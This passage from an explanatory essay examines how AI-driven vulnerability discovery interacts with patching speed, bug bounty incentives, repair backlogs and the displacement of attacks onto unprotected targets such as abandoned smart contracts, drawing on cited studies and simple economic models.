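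AI could also shorten the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack. Murphy and Stone cite a 2017 study in which turning a flaw into a working attack took about three weeks on average. Suppose attackers start on the day a fix comes out. A company that installs it after 14 days is safe, and one that takes 60 days is exposed for 39. If AI cuts the three weeks to one day, the slower company is exposed for 59 days and the faster one, previously safe, for 13. Murphy and Stone therefore warn that slow organisations can't protect themselves merely by catching up with today's best defenders.

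The number of fixes makes this harder. Horne said that large software companies were now repairing hundreds of flaws in one update, and that Linux developers had fixed more than 1,000 in a month. In *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026), the NCSC told organisations to prepare for fixes to decades of neglected problems. A fix protects those who install it but can also show attackers what was wrong, so faster discovery may leave organisations that are slow to install fixes worse off than if nobody had found the flaws.

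One objection is that most of these organisations were open to attack before AI. The weak passwords in the FortiGate campaign, for example, would have been just as easy to guess in 2020. Slow updating can't by itself explain a sudden rise in attacks if it was equally common the year before. Murphy and Stone could accept this, since they attribute the change to attackers having more time to spare. Routine-activity theory explains the rise less well, because it takes the supply of offenders as given.

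Slow organisations are also so common that they would make up most of the victims even if attackers chose at random. If 68% of businesses update slowly, as the British government survey suggests, and 68% of victims did too, slow businesses would be at no extra risk. If the share among victims were 90%, a slow business would be about four times as likely to become a victim as a fast one. The NCSC believes good basic security would have prevented nearly all the attacks it has seen, but that covers much more than prompt updates. No published figures compare how quickly victims and other organisations installed updates.

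## Bug bounties and the defenders' use of the same tools

An organisation can fix only the flaws it knows about. The AI tools that make theft cheaper also make it cheaper to find flaws and report them for bug bounties. Whether this helps the organisation depends on who finds each flaw first, what that person does with it, and how quickly the organisation fixes it.

### A legal wage for the same skill

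In Ehrlich's terms, a bounty is a legal wage for work that a thief could also do. Someone who finds a flaw that puts *V* dollars at risk can report it for a share *b* of that sum. By the break-even formula, stealing the money instead nets *mV* − *k* − *qF*, the thief's share minus cash-out costs and expected punishment. The cost of finding the flaw doesn't affect the choice, because the finder has already incurred it.

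The table assumes a 10% bounty, a thief who keeps 80% of the money and spends $5,000 on cash-out, and a punishment the thief would pay $2 million to avoid.

| Money at risk | Bounty | Theft, after cash-out | Chance of punishment at which both pay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $5,000 | $35,000 | 1.5% |
| $1 million | $100,000 | $795,000 | 35% |
| $10 million | $1 million | $7,995,000 | None: theft pays better even if punishment is certain |

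A small risk of arrest can make reporting the better choice for a minor flaw, but not for one worth $10 million. Longer prison sentences for bigger thefts would narrow the difference. For a thief whom no court can reach, theft pays better than reporting in every row.

Most people who find flaws presumably wouldn't steal anyway, and a reputation for good reports can lead to other work. But the reward is less certain than assumed in the table. Programmes pay only for the first valid report of a flaw, and reviewers sometimes reject genuine reports. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) describes how the security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys and earned nothing, because it would have had to carry out an attack to get the proof reviewers wanted.

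For flaws in phones and browsers, the finder can also sell to a broker. One reportedly offered $5 million to $7 million in 2024 for an unknown way into iPhones, according to Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*

Higher rewards bring in more reports. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compares the reports Google received before and after it raised its top reward from $31,337 to $101,010 in July 2024. The average payment for a severe flaw rose from $2,292 to $7,558, and the number of severe flaws reported rose from 9.9 to 15.3 a month. Google paid about $17,000 for each additional severe flaw, because the higher rate also went to people who would have reported anyway. The number of newcomers hardly changed, but a few of them were unusually productive. They may have come from other companies' programmes,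 in which case those companies lost some of the reports that Google gained.

### More researchers, but hardly more programmes

Immunefi's figures for critical findings, the most serious kind, cover January to November of each year.

| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers with a critical finding | 107 | 207 | +93% |
| Paid for critical findings | $6.1 million | $13.7 million | +125% |
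| Programmes with a critical finding | 79 | 85 | +8% |

The number of people who found critical flaws at Immunefi almost doubled, but better pay is unlikely to explain the increase. The average payment per researcher rose only from about $57,000 to $66,000, and Google had tripled its pay without attracting more newcomers. A more likely reason is that searching for flaws became cheaper, although the figures don't show who used AI.

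The extra researchers found critical flaws in only slightly more programmes. Immunefi covers more than 650 projects, according to The Block, so roughly seven in eight had no critical finding in 2026. Some of these may have had no critical flaws left. But researchers also have good reason to concentrate on the programmes that pay most, just as thieves who are short of time start with the richest targets.

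Projects without bounties gain little from the extra searching, because researchers earn nothing for checking their code. A thief can still take as much from them as from a project with a bounty. If thieves find fewer flaws in well-searched projects, they may move on to those without bounties, which would be displacement. There may be some diffusion of benefits where projects copy each other's code, because a flaw found in one may exist in the rest. But thieves can also learn from a published fix what to look for in the copies.

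### Worthless reports

AI has also made worthless reports easy to produce. Bugcrowd, another company that runs bounties, said its queue grew 334% in three weeks. The curl project ended its bounty in January 2026 after receiving large numbers of AI-generated reports. Other programmes now require a deposit or a working demonstration, and Immunefi limits newcomers to one report a day until they earn their first payment.

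Oyama and colleagues modelled the effect of such rules. In the model, a company posts a bounty, and researchers join until their expected earnings just cover the cost of taking part. They then race attackers to find the same serious flaws. Stricter rules raise researchers' costs but not attackers', because attackers never use the platform. In the main example, which uses invented values, a 36% rise in the cost of taking part reduces the number of expert researchers from 26 to 9, and attackers are first to find about 40% more of the serious flaws.

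The company spends less on reviewing reports, so it can still benefit overall if reviewing is expensive enough. Each remaining researcher also wins more often, so the platform could conclude that the rules are working even when they harm the company.

The model may exaggerate the harm. It leaves out worthless reports, which the rules exist to reduce. It also assumes that researchers and attackers look for the same flaws. Oyama and colleagues cite RAND data in which the chance of two parties finding the same flaw was under 1% over 90 days and about 40% over 14 years. So in the short run, losing a researcher would give attackers few extra flaws. AI could increase the overlap if both sides use similar models. In the 2025 sweep of new smart contracts, other people soon found both flaws the agents had found, but two cases are weak evidence.

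### Where the tenfold gap comes from

Gervais and Zhou's break-even values, $6,000 for an attacker and $60,000 for a bounty hunter, might suggest that AI is inherently better suited to theft. But both sides in the comparison use the same tool at the same price and have an even chance of winning the race to each flaw. If *ρ* is the share of contracts with a flaw and *c* is the cost of a check, the expected gain per check is

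*ρV*/2 − *c* for an attacker and *ρbV*/2 − *c* for a bounty hunter.

The break-even values are therefore 2*c*/*ρ* and 2*c*/(*bρ*), and they differ only because *b* is set at 10%. A 50% bounty would lower the bounty hunter's break-even value to $12,000.

An owner who would lose the full amount has a *b* of 1, so the gap disappears. If the owner checks the contract before publishing it, no rival can find the flaw first, and the break-even value halves to $3,000, assuming a thief would otherwise have found the flaw. The owner also has no laundering fees or fear of arrest, which raise the attacker's break-even value above $6,000. On these numbers, owners who check their own code have the advantage.

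But the developers of a contract often don't own the money in it. If a $100,000 theft would cost them only $5,000 in lost fees, their *b* is 0.05, and they have less reason to pay for a check than a bounty hunter does. If the developers have abandoned the contract, *b* may be close to zero.

Bounties may also be worth much less than a tenth of the money at risk. Immunefi has paid researchers more than $140 million and says it has helped prevent over $25 billion in losses, according to The Block. That is about 0.6 cents for each dollar saved, which would raise a bounty hunter's break-even value to about $1.1 million. The $25 billion may include money that no thief would have taken, so the true share is probably higher.

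Thieves can also reinvest more than bounty hunters. Gervais and Zhou point out that a $100,000 theft pays for 33,000 further checks at $3 each, while a $10,000 bounty pays for 3,300. The difference matters most for people who start with little money.

A rescuer also has to be quick. Gervais and Zhou write in their summary that a week's delay cuts the chance of success from 86–89% to 6–21%. The first range covers only whether the tool would have finished before the thief struck, while the second also includes the tool's failures to produce a working attack. Excluding those failures, o3-pro would have finished in time in 86% of cases if it started immediately, 50% after a day's delay and 39% after a week's. Most of the drop comes in the first day, so someone who checks new contracts within hours has a large advantage over someone who starts a day later.

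### Could defenders find everything?

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a strong AI model. Firefox 150, released in April 2026, included fixes for 271 flaws the model had found, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. (A zero-day is a flaw whose owner has not yet released a fix.) Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, called such flaws "finite" and said defenders can "finally find them all", according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*.

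Early access lets defenders find some flaws before attackers can. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview had a seven-month lead. In that time, a team that found 10% of the remaining flaws each month would find about half of the flaws present at the start. But only a handful of organisations had access at first, so everyone else had to wait for them to fix shared software.

Owners can also check new code before attackers see it. If both sides have equally good tools, the check should leave only flaws that the attackers' tools are likely to miss too. A stronger model may find those flaws later, so owners would have to repeat the check with each new generation of models.

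The computer scientist Adam Chlipala also recommends formal verification, according to the summary of his argument in *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026). Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program cannot contain a certain type of flaw, so that nobody has to find and fix each instance. Sistany agrees but warns that a proof is only as good as the description of what the program should do. If the designers trusted the wrong part of the system, the program can be proved to match its description and still contain their mistake.

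Holley's argument depends on how many flaws remain. In 2004 the security researcher Eric Rescorla pointed out that if flaws are plentiful, removing one hardly changes an attacker's chance of finding another. An earlier Claude model had found 22 flaws in Firefox, and the stronger one then found 271, so there were many more flaws than the first search had found. If the next strong model finds far fewer, that would be better evidence that few remain.

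Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) agrees that the technology favours defenders, provided they can fix the flaws and get the fixes to users quickly, which many organisations can't do.

### When repair is the bottleneck

Pesoli and colleagues divide the cost of dealing with a flaw into five parts: finding a suspected flaw, confirming it, showing that it matters, preparing a fix, and reviewing and releasing it. AI has most clearly reduced the cost of finding suspected flaws. In the earlier Firefox project, Anthropic submitted 112 reports, and 22 turned out to be vulnerabilities. If an expert costs $100 to $250 an hour and spends half an hour to two hours on each report, confirmation alone costs about $255 to $2,545 per vulnerability, even if the AI search is free.

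A thief can skip much of this work because he doesn't have to prepare a fix or check that it breaks nothing else. For many open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and reuse, volunteers do the work in their spare time. Pesoli and colleagues worry that companies that depend on these programs will send more bug reports without paying for more repairs.

Organisations were falling behind on repairs before the strongest models arrived. Sistany cites figures from the telecoms company Verizon on flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. Organisations fully fixed 26% of them in 2025, down from 38% in 2024, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. The workload grew by 78%. If the 26% and 38% are shares of that workload, organisations made about a fifth more repairs in 2025 but still fell further behind.

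The flaws that remain may also be the more dangerous ones. Sistany argues that owners tend to start with the flaws that are cheapest to fix, which leaves basic design mistakes that affect many parts of a system. The owner's list of unfixed flaws then becomes worth stealing, since it shows a thief where to attack. AI can write some fixes, but companies still have to test them, adapt them for older versions and persuade customers to install them. Sistany admits that no published breakdown of repair costs shows which of these steps is the bottleneck.

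Under a June 2026 directive, US federal civilian agencies must fix the most dangerous flaws within three days but can leave the least urgent until the next major upgrade. Attackers can read the criteria for these deadlines and may be able to work out where the unfixed flaws are.

*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models the finding and fixing of software flaws as a queue. Programmers introduce flaws, searchers find them and add them to a list, and a repair team with limited capacity works through the list. If programmers introduce no new flaws, searchers eventually run out of flaws to find. Otherwise the list keeps growing for as long as searchers find flaws faster than the team can fix them.

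Suppose a company has 2,400 hidden flaws, adds 100 a month and can fix 120 a month. If AI finds the old flaws evenly over a year, along with the new ones as they appear, the company learns of 300 flaws a month and has 2,160 known but unfixed flaws at the end of the year. After that, only the 100 new flaws are found each month, so the backlog shrinks by 20 a month and takes nine years to clear. If the company had doubled its repair capacity at the start, the backlog would have reached only 720 and taken about five more months to clear.

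In Faghani's simulation of 260 connected systems, AI finds flaws eight times faster than before. Doubling repair capacity left a risk score of 0.66, separating the systems so that break-ins spread less easily left 0.83, and doing both left 0.62. Added repair capacity therefore worked better than separation, although the network has a few central hubs and Faghani suggests in the summary that separation can do more than faster repair in such networks. The simulation uses assumed values, so its results are weak evidence about any real company.

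Defenders can be limited by how slowly they discover flaws, not only by how slowly they fix them. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models attackers who multiply while a flaw remains open. In one version, the expected number of attacks stays finite only if the attackers' growth rate is lower than both the rate at which defenders discover flaws and the rate at which they fix them. In its numerical example, AI speeds up both sides, but slow discovery becomes the limit and the number of attacks grows without bound. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) finds that successful attacks can rise more than proportionally even if both sides improve equally. It also finds that adjusting repair effort as conditions change could cut the number of open flaws by over 90% on the same budget, so some of the backlog may come from poor priorities.

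### Targets that nobody protects

Stronger defences can also push attackers towards other victims. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models AI as making attacks more powerful and each unit of defence less effective. Under one set of invented values for Bono's formula, attacks succeed a third of the time. If AI then doubles the power of the attack and halves the effect of each unit of defence, the success rate rises to 57%. The defender would need six times as much defence to bring it back to a third.

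Bono argues that a company's security spending protects it partly by pushing attackers toward other companies. Sharing warnings would help everyone, but a company that shares gets only a small part of the benefit, so companies share too little. This part of the argument is informal, because the mathematical model has only one defender. It may also be too pessimistic, since studies of ordinary crime have usually found that less crime moves elsewhere than is prevented. But the offenders in those studies could not examine thousands of targets automatically.

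When attackers and defenders both have the tools, the most exposed targets are those where nobody has both a reason to look for flaws and the ability to fix them. Large software companies have both, but small smart contracts often depend entirely on their developers. If cash-out costs and expected punishment total $5,000, Gervais and Zhou's attacker would break even on a contract holding about $11,000, so contracts holding between $11,000 and $60,000 would attract thieves but not bounty hunters. A check costing a few dollars could protect many of these contracts if their developers run it and can act on the result.

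Older systems are harder to protect. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* predicts that attackers will target open-source software most, and describes internet-connected cars and household appliances as particularly vulnerable. Checks before release come too late for software already in use, where Sistany thinks most of the danger lies. An organisation that runs an old program may learn of a flaw but be unable to get a fix from the supplier because it has gone out of business.

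Abandoned smart contracts are probably the hardest case. Even if a researcher finds the flaw first, there may be nobody to report it to and no way to change the code. The researcher could take the money and return it to its owners, as an anonymous outsider did in the 2025 sweep, but taking it looks the same as theft on the public record. Developers can reduce the legal risk by giving rescuers permission, but they have to do it before they leave.
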